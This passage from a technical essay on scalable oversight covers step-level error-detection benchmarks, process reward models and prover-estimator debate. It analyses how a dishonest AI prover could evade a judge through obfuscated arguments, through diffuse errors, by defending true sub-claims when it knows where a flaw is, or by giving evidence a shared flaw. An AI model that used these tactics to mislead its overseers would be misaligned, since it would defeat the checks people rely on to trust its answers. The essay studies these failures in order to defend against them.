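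The strictest judgement probably worked best because the judges tended to believe what they read. For most steps, the average probability they gave was above 50 percent, even when the claim was false. They also disagreed widely about the same step, which is a serious problem for the weakest-step rule in longer arguments. If judges had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting each sound step, a sound argument with four steps would fail 34 percent of the time, and one with 100 steps would almost never pass.

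Ought examined the mistakes made with the settings in the third row. It counted nine false claims that passed, although its percentages imply eight. One was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, Ebert called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". He meant that they were immature adults, which was clear from remarks in various parts of the review, including one that a member had graduated from college. But the opposing expert could only quote passages of about 200 characters, while a whole review might have 5,000, and no passage that short showed that the claim was false.

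According to Ought, in many arguments a false claim was more than 60 percent likely given a quotation alone, but less than 10 percent likely given the whole review. The judges who accepted the step responded reasonably to what they saw. The evidence against the claim was spread across the review in pieces too small to count for much individually.

Scattered evidence also led the judges to reject true claims. In one film review, a paragraph describes the small humiliations that a woman called Ruth suffers before she snaps. The whole paragraph gives a favourable impression of the film, but no single sentence gives much evidence of the film's quality. Twelve true claims failed under these settings, and Ought attributed six of those failures partly to indirect or ambiguous evidence.

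Another false claim passed because of a gap between the sub-claims and the conclusion. The claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's *political statement* had spread worldwide despite a ban in China. The sub-claims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. In fact, the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could not point this out, because no quotation from the review said that the sub-claims failed to support the conclusion.

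Ought proposed letting opponents make their own claims, each supported by quotations. An opponent could then claim that several remarks show that the activists are adults, and the judge could weigh those remarks together as one step. Ought had not yet tried this. It would help only if the opponent could fit enough of the scattered evidence into something short enough for one judge to read.

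## How well do people and models find the first wrong step?

AI developers now train models to score an argument one step at a time, as Ought asked its judges to do. A *process reward model* reads a problem and a partly written solution and scores the latest step. Developers use these scores to choose among solutions and as rewards when they train another model.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, popularized the method. They paid people to label about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems as good, neutral or bad. Human labels are expensive, so others later had a model finish the solution many times from a given step and used the share of correct final answers as that step's score. This score depends on which model finishes the solution, and it is misleading when the model reaches the right answer despite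 a wrong step.

### Labelling the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to mathematics problems ranging from grade-school sums to olympiad questions. A grader has to name the earliest wrong step or report that every step is correct. The researchers didn't label steps after the first error, because it is unclear what would make those steps correct. For example, if a solver finds that x is 2 when it is 3, then doubles it to get 4, the doubling is valid but uses the wrong number.

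Other researchers do label later steps, but their rules differ. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts the doubling as wrong because it builds on a mistake. It also marks a step wrong if it lacks sufficient justification, as a strict olympiad marker would. *AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which covers answers to questions about sound recordings, labels a later step according to how it uses the error. If a model wrongly reports that a dog is barking, a later step that merely restates this counts as correct, but one that uses the bark to choose an answer counts as wrong. The number of wrong steps in a solution therefore depends partly on the annotator's rule, even when everyone agrees about the original mistake.

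### Scores on ProcessBench and harder tests

Zheng and colleagues combine two figures into one score. Let $a$ be the share of flawed solutions in which the grader names the right step, and $b$ the share of sound solutions that it passes. The score is

$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

usually multiplied by 100. A grader that passes everything scores 0, and so does one that finds fault with everything.

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar test built from 3,595 solutions to problems in science and logic. Hard2Verify uses 200 solutions by leading 2025 models to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports on one of the newest reward models.

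| Grader | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (2024) | 87.9 | – | – |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 84.4 | 64.4 | – |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 81.0 | 56.7 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 58.9 | – |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (reward model) | 78.3 | 37.4 | 37.3 |
| GPRM-14B (reward model) | 75.8 | – | – |

Companies have since released stronger models, so the table probably understates what the best graders could do at the end of 2026. The reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores about half as high outside ProcessBench, so a good ProcessBench score is weak evidence that a model can find mistakes in general.

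Graders also fail in different ways. On LSR-Ben's flawed solutions, GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning flagged a step before the first error 42 percent of the time and passed over the error 18 percent of the time. For four reward models, the averages were 23 percent and 53 percent. On Hard2Verify, the weaker models accepted almost everything. Llama-3.3-70B scored 2.5 there, compared with 58.0 on ProcessBench.

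Scores also depend on how the task is worded. When Pandit and colleagues asked GPT-5 to grade every step and then took the first one it marked wrong, its score rose from 69.7 to 75.7. They suggest that grading each step makes a model check more carefully.

### How often experts name the same step

The annotators for ProcessBench had doctoral-level training in mathematics. They still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three annotators labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if necessary, a fifth joined until three had given the same label. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions that never got three matching labels, which were about 30 percent of the total.

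The first three annotators agreed on 88 percent of the sound solutions that were kept, but only 54 percent of the flawed ones. They agreed on roughly 46 percent of all the solutions they read, including the discarded ones.

From these figures, we can estimate that an annotator picked at random from those who labelled each solution would have scored about 91 on the test. This is probably an overestimate of how well a person would do, because the annotators' own votes helped decide the labels. A model that scores in the high eighties is therefore nearly as close to the labels as a trained mathematician, and much of the remaining gap may come from the labels themselves.

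Agreement was lower in physics. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models on 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. Physicists labelled most of the 237 solutions, and two AI models labelled all of them after debating each one. When physicists and models both named a wrong step, they named the same one 51 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent by chance. In a pilot, pairs of human annotators agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43 percent of the time on the exact step.

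| Test | Agreement on the label | Disputed cases | A failed solution with no wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | First three agreed on 54% of flawed solutions kept | Up to two more annotators, then discarded | Discarded (under 1% of cases) |
| LSR-Ben | All three agreed on 76% of solutions kept, apparently after discussion | Two rounds of discussion, then discarded if there was no majority | Discarded |
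| Hard2Verify | Not stated | Three rounds of review | Impossible, since a solution fails only if a step does |
| AudioProcessBench | Over 95% on error positions, in 200 solutions on which two AI annotators already agreed | A third person, then discarded if all three differed | Allowed |
| The Answer Is Not the Argument | 51% on the exact step | The lead author decided | Allowed, but no solution kept this label |

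The last column matters most for diffuse errors, where the correct label is that the solution failed but no single step is wrong. Zheng et al. and Sun et al. removed these solutions.

However, we can't assume that the discarded solutions contained diffuse errors, because the reference answer is often wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of three physics tests drawn from public sources, in which experts traced 148 of 152 cases to faults in the test or its grading and four to the model. Yeadon and colleagues found faulty reference answers for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed. They also dropped questions with more than one defensible answer, such as one that asked how long a metal part would last under repeated stress. The reference answer assumed a limit of ten million cycles, but one million is equally standard, so a model that chose it would be marked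 wrong without having made a mistake.

Yeadon and colleagues let annotators say that a wrong answer had no clearly locatable error. In the final labels, all 83 solutions with wrong answers contained a false step. This is some evidence that diffuse errors are rare in solutions of about a dozen steps to problems with exact answers. It is weaker evidence about forecasts or policy arguments, where most steps are estimates and reasonable people accept a range of values.

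### Where an error begins and where it shows

A step may look correct until a later step reveals its error. A grader who reads forward and stops at the first suspicious step will then blame the wrong one. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents PRO, a procedure designed for this problem that needs no training and runs on an ordinary language model.

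PRO checks whether each step follows from what came before and whether it properly supports the next step. If a step follows but doesn't properly support the next one, PRO splits the two steps into smaller pieces and checks again. It then lists up to five steps where the error might have begun, rewrites each one, and tests whether the rewritten version fits with the steps around it. The model uses all this evidence to make the final choice.

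Wang and colleagues compared PRO with a method that only checks forward. In one test, they planted errors in sums arranged as number triangles, which let them vary the length of the reasoning. On the smallest triangles, the forward method scored 99 percent and PRO scored 98. On the largest, the forward method scored 47 percent and PRO scored 57. In a test on medical reasoning, also with planted errors, PRO located more of the errors with all four language models tested, but it also rejected more sound solutions.

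The advantage nearly disappears on mistakes that models made naturally. On the grade-school part of ProcessBench, the published accuracies imply that PRO beat the forward method by at most about one point in $F_1$, and it did slightly worse with one of the four models. Those solutions average only about five steps, so there are few steps between where an error begins and where it shows.

Zhang and colleagues also found that later steps help a model judge earlier ones. Their reward model reads the whole solution, along with its own verdicts on earlier steps, before it judges a step. In one analysis, adding the later steps cut the share of cases in which the model named the wrong step from 37.6 to 15.7 percent. Much of the gain came from solutions that try an approach that fails, then use what the failure revealed. Without the later steps, a grader takes the failed attempt for a mistake.

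Neither method would help with the surveyor's pipeline if the judge's tolerance stayed at five centimetres, because every length would pass and support the next running total.

### Does knowing the right answer help?

Graders often know that a conclusion is false before they start looking for the mistake. Yeadon and colleagues tested whether this helps by having eight models grade the 237 physics solutions, first without the right answer and later with it. The table gives averages over the models.

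| | Without the right answer | With the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Telling flawed solutions from sound ones (balanced accuracy) | 63.7% | 79.6% |
| Naming the exact first wrong step in a flawed solution | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| Passing a flawed solution, or naming no step in it | 38.3% | 16.5% |
| Naming a step after the first wrong one | 20.9% | 34.7% |

When the models knew the answer, they became much better at detecting that something was wrong but improved less at locating the error. They now detected many errors they had previously missed, but placed them at too late a step. Yeadon and colleagues note that this is consistent with a grader working backward from the conclusion, though their experiment can't establish that the models did so.

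Most of the improvement came from comparing answers. A rule that flags every solution with a wrong final answer would have had a balanced accuracy of 88.8 percent, higher than the eight models' average, even though it doesn't locate errors. Another 24 solutions reached the right answer despite a false step. The models caught slightly fewer of these errors when they knew the answer, but the sample is too small to be sure the decline was real.

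Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the models false reference answers. When the models were given a solution's own wrong answer as the correct one, they flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer. In 98 of the 177 cases where a model had found the exact wrong step without help, it passed the solution when given the false answer.

In the reverse test, the models read sound solutions alongside a wrong answer presented as correct. They flagged these solutions 58 percentage points more often than before, and 83 percent of the new flags were on a step in the reasoning rather than on the final answer. So a grader who believes a conclusion is false will often name a bad step even when there is none. This is a serious problem for diffuse errors, because a judge who knows the conclusion is false may blame a sound step and stop looking.

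### Finding the step that made a team of agents fail

The first wrong step may not be the one that caused the failure. In an example that Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators, the second step of a solution uses $2R$ as the height from which a body falls, when the height given in the problem is $R$. The seventh step contains a separate mistake, which determines the final number. Yeadon and colleagues told annotators to label the second step, to avoid the harder judgement of which mistake mattered most.

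Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, show that a model can still answer correctly after a first error. They inserted a false sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the private reasoning of several models and let them continue. In 55 to 78 percent of grade-school problems, models from the DeepSeek-R1 family gave the right final answer even though their reasoning had ended with a wrong answer.

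People who repair multi-agent AI systems care more about the step that caused the failure than about the first wrong step. The 2025 dataset Who&When contains logs of failed tasks from 127 such systems. In each log, annotators marked the decisive step, meaning the earliest one whose correction would have made the task succeed. The best method tested identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2 percent.

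Later results are better, though on different data. Zhang and colleagues tested their reward model on logs of agents that had failed at household tasks, online shopping and general research questions. Although trained only on mathematics, the model identified the earliest critical error in 54.0 percent of the logs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 identified it in 28.0 percent when asked directly, 18.7 percent with a binary search and 12.0 percent with a brute-force search. As in the factoring example, binary search works only if the searcher can tell which half contains the error.

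A grader might also seem skilled just by guessing the positions where errors are most common. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) checks for this by comparing graders with the best guess from position alone. On flawed ProcessBench solutions, that guess is right 19 percent of the time for grade-school problems and 23 percent for the hardest olympiad set. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, got 52 and 33 percent, so it does find errors, but it is only modestly better than guessing on the hardest set.

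All these tests treat a single step as the answer, unlike *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* and Sharma's payment simulation. But even Sharma's paired faults were definite malfunctions, not small errors that a judge would accept.

### What a high score says about hidden errors

A test whose labels come from people can't contain many hidden errors, meaning errors that nobody involved can find. If every annotator misses a wrong step, the solution is labeled sound when its final answer happens to be right and discarded when the answer is wrong. Many of the hardest cases are probably also among the 30 percent that ProcessBench discarded because its annotators couldn't agree. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this may have removed especially difficult problems.

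A high score therefore shows that a model can find errors that experts also find, which is useful because models are faster and cheaper. But it doesn't show that the model could find the false claim in an obfuscated argument. Such an argument may have a million leaves, while the solutions in ProcessBench average between five and nine steps.

Planted errors are better for this purpose, because whoever plants an error knows where it is even if no grader can find it. In the number triangles, a small example of this approach, both methods found nearly every error in short chains of reasoning but missed about half in the longest. Researchers could extend this test to much longer arguments, and to steps that are hard to check for reasons other than length.

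### Testing for diffuse errors

None of these tests measures whether a grader can recognise a diffuse error, and several methods assume that diffuse errors don't occur. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a reward model using only final answers. It assumes that a solution is correct exactly when all its steps are correct, so a failed solution must contain a wrong step, and training teaches the model to find one.

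Doubtful steps also tend to disappear from the data. When Zheng and colleagues trained a reward model on the labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, they counted neutral steps as good. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) leaves neutral steps out of the score on a test of reasoning about images, where annotators could also use that label. AudioProcessBench's instructions tell its AI annotators to prefer "correct" if they are still unsure what they heard after listening again. Each choice is reasonable for finding definite mistakes, but together they remove most of the evidence that many steps are slightly off.

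A model that scores the whole argument so far, rather than only the latest step, could detect a gradual decline. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) estimates the probability that the reasoning is still valid after each step, and picks the first step where it falls below 50 percent as the error. If the probability started at 100 percent and fell by one percentage point per step, the method would pick the 51st step, even though it did no more damage than the others. The full list of probabilities would show the steady decline, but the test only requires the model to identify one step.

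A direct test would need arguments whose errors are known and whose steps have already passed inspection. Suppose a forecast multiplies 20 estimates, and experts who see one estimate at a time accept anything within 5 percent of the truth. A researcher could prepare three versions:

| Version | Errors in the estimates | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden error | One is 81% too high | 81% too high |
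| Diffuse error | All 20 are 3% too high | 81% too high |
| Errors that cancel | Ten are 3% too high and ten 3% too low | 1% too low |

Graders would say whether they trust the forecast and which estimates, if any, are to blame. They could also answer "no single estimate". Some graders would learn beforehand that the forecast is wrong. The share of these graders who blamed one estimate in the second version would measure false blame, which the experiment with false reference answers suggests could be common.

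The third version is needed because a grader could catch every diffuse error by distrusting all long forecasts. Its estimates are exactly as inaccurate as those in the second version, so a grader who checks only the size of each error can't tell the two forecasts apart. The grader would have to notice that the errors in one forecast are all in the same direction.

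## Can a debate be judged without finding the flaw?

A programmer who reviews a thousand-line function may be sure that it contains a bug without knowing where. She would lose a recursive debate about it, because she would have to pick out the faulty part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed *prover-estimator debate* so that a debater in her position could win. The *prover* makes a claim and splits it into sub-claims, and the *estimator* says only how likely each sub-claim is to be true. The prover must then pick a sub-claim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If the argument is flawed but neither debater can locate the flaw, the prover can only guess, and gains nothing on average by guessing.

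### How a round works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in June 2025 and a corrected version in July 2026. In the corrected version, the organisers first fix the number of rounds, $d$, and a number $\rho$ (at least 1) that limits how fragile an argument may be. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is. She receives $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ times the probability he gave to her answer, on average. The rounds then count down from $k=d$ to $k=1$:

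1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability $p$ for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into $q$ sub-claims, with an agreed rule for combining their answers. The rule might require all of them to be true, or most of them.
3. The estimator gives each sub-claim a probability, which may depend on the answers to the sub-claims before it.
4. A random draw turns these probabilities into a yes or no for each sub-claim. The rule turns those answers into a yes ($m=1$) or no ($m=0$) for the current claim.
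5. The prover receives $\rho^{-k}\,a\,(m-p)$, where $a$ is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 otherwise.
6. She picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

After the last round, the judge rules on the remaining claim. The prover receives $a(m-p)$, where $m$ is the judge's answer, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

The rewards before the judge's ruling test whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose he gave a claim a probability of 30 percent, but his probabilities for its sub-claims imply 80 percent. A prover who said that 30 percent was too low gains half the stake on average. With $\rho=4$ and five rounds, the opening reward is at most 1/4,096, the stakes in the rounds rise from 1/1,024 to 1/4, and the stake on the judge's ruling is 1. An honest prover can therefore recover her early losses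 late in the debate.

### One false sub-claim among twelve

Suppose, as in the factoring example, that the prover falsely claims a product of two large primes is prime. The prover splits the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 12 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of these 12 claims is false, but neither knows which.

The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each sub-claim a 1/12 chance of being false. To keep these probabilities consistent with his 0, he makes each depend on the sub-claims before it. The first has a 1/12 chance of being false, the second has a 1/11 chance if the first is true, and so on. Every random draw then contains exactly one false sub-claim, so he loses nothing on the test of his consistency.

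The prover now has to pick a range. If she says that his 11/12 is too low, she is betting that the range contains no factor. Once the truth about it comes out, she gains 1/12 of the stake if she was right and loses 11/12 of it if she was wrong. On average she gains

$$\tfrac{11}{12}\times\tfrac{1}{12}-\tfrac{1}{12}\times\tfrac{11}{12}=0.$$

The opposite bet also averages zero. With $q$ sub-claims, the estimator answers $1/q$ in the same way.

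If the debate doesn't reveal whether the range contains a factor, the prover splits it into 12 smaller ranges, and the estimator gives each a 1/144 chance of containing one. After five rounds this chance is 1/248,832, and the judge will almost certainly find no factor in the last range. The prover then gains about four millionths of a point, but once in 248,832 debates she loses nearly a whole point. An honest prover with a sturdy enough argument would have earned 1/4,096 of a point for saying that the number isn't prime, so lying earns fewer points even though nobody has found the factor.

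### What the estimator has to know

This defence fails if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. She can then pick one of the 11 true sub-claims, say that his estimate of 11/12 is too low, and defend the sub-claim honestly. If she has good enough arguments for it, then with $\rho=4$ and five rounds she earns at least 1/3,072, which is more than the 1/4,096 she would have earned by telling the truth from the start.

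A reader raised this problem in response to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a forum post that explains the protocol. Irving replied that the debaters are supposed to be the same model or very similar ones, and that the estimator might also need to see the prover's reasoning. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, Irving expects it to find arguments that the estimator can't answer.

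### What honest and dishonest provers can earn

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. *Completeness* protects an honest prover. If she can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is sturdy enough for the chosen $\rho$, then whatever the estimator does, her average reward $R$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[R]\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}.$$

*Soundness* limits what a dishonest prover can earn. For every prover there is an estimator who holds her average reward over all questions to

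$$\mathbb{E}[R]\ \le\ \frac{P(\text{her answer is right})}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is an allowance that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. With $\rho=4$ and five rounds, a prover who lies on a tenth of the questions earns at most $0.9/4{,}096+\eta$. Honesty therefore pays better if $\eta$ is below about 1/41,000. Soundness holds even when the dishonest argument is fragile and obfuscated.

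The proof starts with an estimator who considers every combination of answers equally likely. Whenever the prover has a bet against him that makes money on average, the proof adjusts his probabilities to remove her profit. After a limited number of adjustments, she has no profitable bet left. But each adjustment uses the true answers, so nobody could do this for a question that people can't answer. The proof shows only that a good enough estimator exists, so training still has to find one.

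The resources the estimator needs are also a problem. The bound in the proof grows with $1/\eta^2$ and with $2^{3q}$, so each additional sub-claim multiplies it by eight. For 12 sub-claims, the factor $2^{3q}$ alone is about 69 billion. A trained estimator might need far less, but the theorem doesn't show this.

Both guarantees concern average rewards. In any one debate, a dishonest prover may score well by luck, so the reward is useful for training but weak evidence that a particular answer is correct.

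### How fragile may an honest argument be?

An argument is *stable* if small changes in the probabilities of its sub-claims change the probability of the main claim only a little. The number $\rho$ measures this. Suppose the estimator gives each sub-claim at most a chance $\varepsilon$ of having the wrong answer. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, however these errors coincide,

$$P(\text{the combined answer is wrong})\le\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

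Suppose 8 of 12 studies support a claim, and the rule is to accept it if more than half do. To overturn the claim, the estimator must be wrong about at least two of the eight. On average he is wrong about at most $8\varepsilon$ of them, so the probability that he is wrong about two or more is at most $8\varepsilon/2=4\varepsilon$. He can reach this limit by doubting a random pair of the eight with probability $4\varepsilon$, since each study is then doubted with probability $\varepsilon$. A two-thirds majority of studies therefore has $\rho=4$, whether it is 8 out of 12 or 60 out of 90.

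Suppose the argument is a chain of 12 true steps and the conclusion needs all of them, so one error is enough to overturn it. As in Adams's theorem, the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances (the *union bound*). Here that sum is $12\varepsilon$, and the chance reaches it if no two errors ever coincide. A conjunction of $q$ true sub-claims therefore has $\rho=q$.

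In both cases, $\rho$ is the number of supporting sub-claims divided by the number that would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. Adams and Levine's telephone survey has a $\rho$ of about 21, because 30 of its 629 answers would have to be wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to sensitivity analysis in a scientific review, where researchers leave out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. They consider an argument with fuzzy judgements inherently unreliable if it depends on very small changes in probability. This is reasonable for a review of studies, but a correct mathematical proof can depend on every one of its steps.

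### A diffuse error by the estimator

The protocol needs stability because a dishonest estimator can also spread his error across many steps. Suppose the main claim is true and the honest prover supports it with a chain of 12 true steps. The estimator gives the claim a probability of 0 and says exactly one step is false, with a 1/12 chance for each. His probabilities are consistent, and he is off by only 1/12 on each step. If he repeats this for five rounds, he is off by only 1/248,832 when the judge rules.

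If the organisers set $\rho$ to 4, the prover earns only 1/248,832, compared with 1/4,096 against an honest estimator. The estimator's lie takes away almost all of her reward, even though no single probability was far off.

The estimator can't do this if each claim rests on 8 of 12 studies. To deny the main claim consistently, he has to give at least one of the eight supporting studies a 1/4 chance of failing. The prover picks that study in each round, and after five rounds he is still off by 1/1,024. She then earns four times as much as she would against an honest estimator.

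The number of debates trainers need before the rewards separate honest from dishonest provers grows roughly as $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of rounds. In ordinary recursive debate, an opponent who has to guess which of $q$ sub-claims is false in each round reaches a single false leaf about once in $q^d$ debates. With 12 sub-claims and five rounds, that is about once in 248,832 debates.

| Support for each claim | Errors that would overturn it | $\rho$ | $\rho^5$ |
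|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 studies, when most must agree | 6 | 2 | 32 |
| 8 of 12 studies | 2 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 7 of 12 studies | 1 | 7 | 16,807 |
| 12 steps, all needed | 1 | 12 | 248,832 |

Debating the chain is no better than guessing, and regrouping its steps doesn't help. A chain of a million steps takes about a million debates whether the prover splits it into halves 20 times or into a thousand parts twice. Small errors also add up most easily in long chains, so the arguments most open to diffuse error are the hardest to defend, even when they are correct.

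### Errors that the judge accepts

The estimator's probabilities don't help if the judge would accept every sub-claim but the main claim is false, as with the surveyor's pipeline and its acceptable lengths and false total. Suppose the rule is that two accurate lengths make an accurate total. An estimator who knows that the total is wrong gives it a probability of 0. If he truthfully says that the lengths are acceptable, he contradicts himself and loses. If he calls them doubtful, he loses when the judge rules on one of them.

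Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that correct answers to the sub-claims always give the correct answer to the claim above. An error budget would restore this assumption, but it would also require all 1,024 lengths to be within their limits. The argument would then be a conjunction with a total $\rho$ of 1,024, which is the hardest form of argument for an honest surveyor to defend.

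In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, a reader asked what would happen if human judges were biased, for example if they always rated negative-sounding claims as improbable. Irving answered that debate speeds up the evaluation of a very large argument. If people would reach the wrong answer even after examining every branch, debate can reach the same wrong answer. Irving added that other protocols might resist some kinds of systematic error.

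### The mistake in the first definition

The June 2025 preprint defined stability wrongly. Its definition required errors to shrink from the sub-claims to the main claim, so that the main claim would be more certain than its sub-claims. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, someone who believes each sub-claim with 90 percent probability should believe the main claim with about 95 percent probability.

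A debate can be judged without finding the flaw if the errors are independent. When three sub-claims are each 90 percent likely and any two are enough to establish the main claim, the main claim is about 97 percent likely. But if exactly two of the three fail in 15 percent of cases, with each pair equally likely, and none fail otherwise, the main claim is only 85 percent likely, even though each sub-claim still fails just 10 percent of the time.

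The first definition did not cover this estimator because it limited the error in each probability *given any answers to the earlier sub-claims*. The estimator in the example exceeds that limit by giving the second sub-claim a 50 percent chance of failing if the first one fails, although he gives it only a 10 percent chance of failing overall. The rules allowed this, so the guarantee for honest provers did not cover all the opponents they might face.

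The July 2026 version limits only the overall chance that each sub-claim's answer is wrong, and lets the errors coincide in any way. Under this assumption, the best-of-three argument has $\rho=3/2$. No argument whose conclusion can fail has a $\rho$ below 1, because the errors the estimator needs to make it fail can always happen together. Errors may therefore grow by a factor of $\rho$ at each level, and the stakes grow by the same factor to compensate.

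### Has the protocol solved the problem?

Beth Barnes praised the mathematics in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* but did not think it should much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. In the comments on the post, Barnes called the title a bit misleading. Barnes and Christiano had described the difficulty of rejecting obfuscated arguments without also rejecting honest ones that look the same. Barnes did not think the new protocol solved their original examples, and pointed out that its stability condition ruled out any proof in which every step has to be correct.

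Irving agreed with Barnes's overall assessment and said that most later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Replying to the objection about stability, Irving said the protocol requires an honest argument to be stable and compact, and requires the prover to know the answers to the argument's sub-claims. Another commenter, Jacob Pfau, thought the result should still change many people's minds, because it showed that obfuscation threatens the usefulness of debate but not its safety.

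Barnes's objection still largely holds for the corrected version. It now allows a conjunction, but only if the organisers set $\rho$ as high as the number of sub-claims, and then the protocol has no advantage over guessing. The honest argument in the factoring example, a calculation showing that a number isn't prime, is also a chain in which every step matters. But the protocol is still better than a judge who rejects every long argument, because it can reward an honest prover whose long argument is stable.

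How much this helps depends on how often true conclusions have stable arguments. Barnes suggested that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have found stable arguments if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. Barnes also thought it might be hard in practice to build obfuscated arguments for arbitrary claims. Pfau proposed a test in which debaters can see a textbook proof, but the judge can't, and they argue over whether the proof uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. It was unclear to Pfau what independent evidence would look like in that debate.

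### When the evidence shares a flaw

The first preprint also proposed making arguments stable by having the prover replace each doubtful sub-claim with many independent pieces of evidence and follow the majority. If each piece is wrong 1 percent of the time, the majority of 11 pieces is wrong less than once in a billion cases. But if the evidence came from 11 studies that all relied on the same faulty laboratory test, they could all be wrong together, and the majority would be wrong 1 percent of the time however many such studies the prover added.

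Even a weak connection between the errors limits what more evidence can add. If every pair of errors has correlation $r$, the average of $n$ items is only as precise as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. This number never exceeds $1/r$. With a correlation of 0.01, 100 items count as 50, 10,000 count as 99, and no quantity of evidence counts as more than 100.

A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, uses this limit to criticise the protocol. Its author says they don't work on debate and that no specialist had checked the argument. The main point is right. Checking the items one at a time can't reveal a shared flaw, because each item is still wrong only 1 percent of the time. A dishonest prover can also choose which flaw the items share.

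The limit of $1/r$ understates the danger to a majority vote because it describes the precision of an average, while a vote fails when more than half the items are wrong at once. If each item is wrong 1 percent of the time and the correlation is 0.01, the post's worst-case inequality gives a failure about once in 2,400 cases. A hundred independent items with the same error rate would fail less than once in $10^{70}$ cases.

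The worst shared flaw is one that makes just over half of the items wrong at once, not all of them, as the post claims. Either flaw makes the majority wrong, but one that affects just over half can occur almost twice as often without raising any item's error rate. The majority can then be wrong nearly 2 percent of the time.

This agrees with the corrected definition, which gives a large unanimous body of evidence a $\rho$ of about 2. The July 2026 version already allows for coinciding errors and no longer includes the construction criticized in the post. So the post's argument doesn't undermine the current guarantees.

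Independence still matters when the debaters choose a rule for combining the sub-claims. If all 12 studies used the faulty test and the judge doesn't know it, the judge will accept each study, and the rule "believe what most studies say" will give a false conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing the majority construction, that asking the judge about each item isn't enough to establish independence. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person given three pieces of evidence could say whether they are independent.

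### Choosing a sub-claim at random

Li and colleagues have a simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. The prover answers every sub-claim herself, and she loses if her argument is too fragile, meaning that its $\rho$ exceeds the agreed limit. Otherwise, her opponent picks a sub-claim at random and the debate continues there. He never has to estimate which sub-claims are false.

Suppose the prover says that 8 of 12 studies support a claim that is false. At least two of the eight must fail to support it, so an opponent who picks one of the eight at random has at least a 1/4 chance of finding a false answer. For more complicated rules, the opponent calculates the probability with which to pick each sub-claim so that he has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of finding a false one. Over $d$ rounds, he catches a false main claim with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho=4$ and five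 rounds, this is 1/1,024, so about 3,100 debates would give him a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once.

This guarantee covers each individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate is only right on average. In the newer protocol, each debater also does best by being honest, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator has to adapt to a particular prover, which Li and colleagues expect to make training less stable.

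Their limit on methods that treat human judgement as a black box leaves little room for improvement. Any such method that gives the right answer at least two thirds of the time needs at least $\rho^d/3$ rulings. This is about 340 rulings for five levels of 8-of-12 majorities, but about 83,000 for five levels of 12-step chains.

The judge may not need a second debater when the result doesn't depend on just a few judgements. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider long computations that rely on many human judgements and whose results stay the same if a small share of them change. The AI system proves that it has combined the judgements correctly, and the judge checks a random sample of them. An incorrect result would require many wrong judgements, so the sample would probably include one.

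Chen and colleagues give the example of a legal contract in which every passage has to be right. Their method fits this example poorly, because one bad passage spoils the contract. They suggest making results more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. But if ten people judge each of 1,000 passages, changing the answers about one passage is still enough to change the result.

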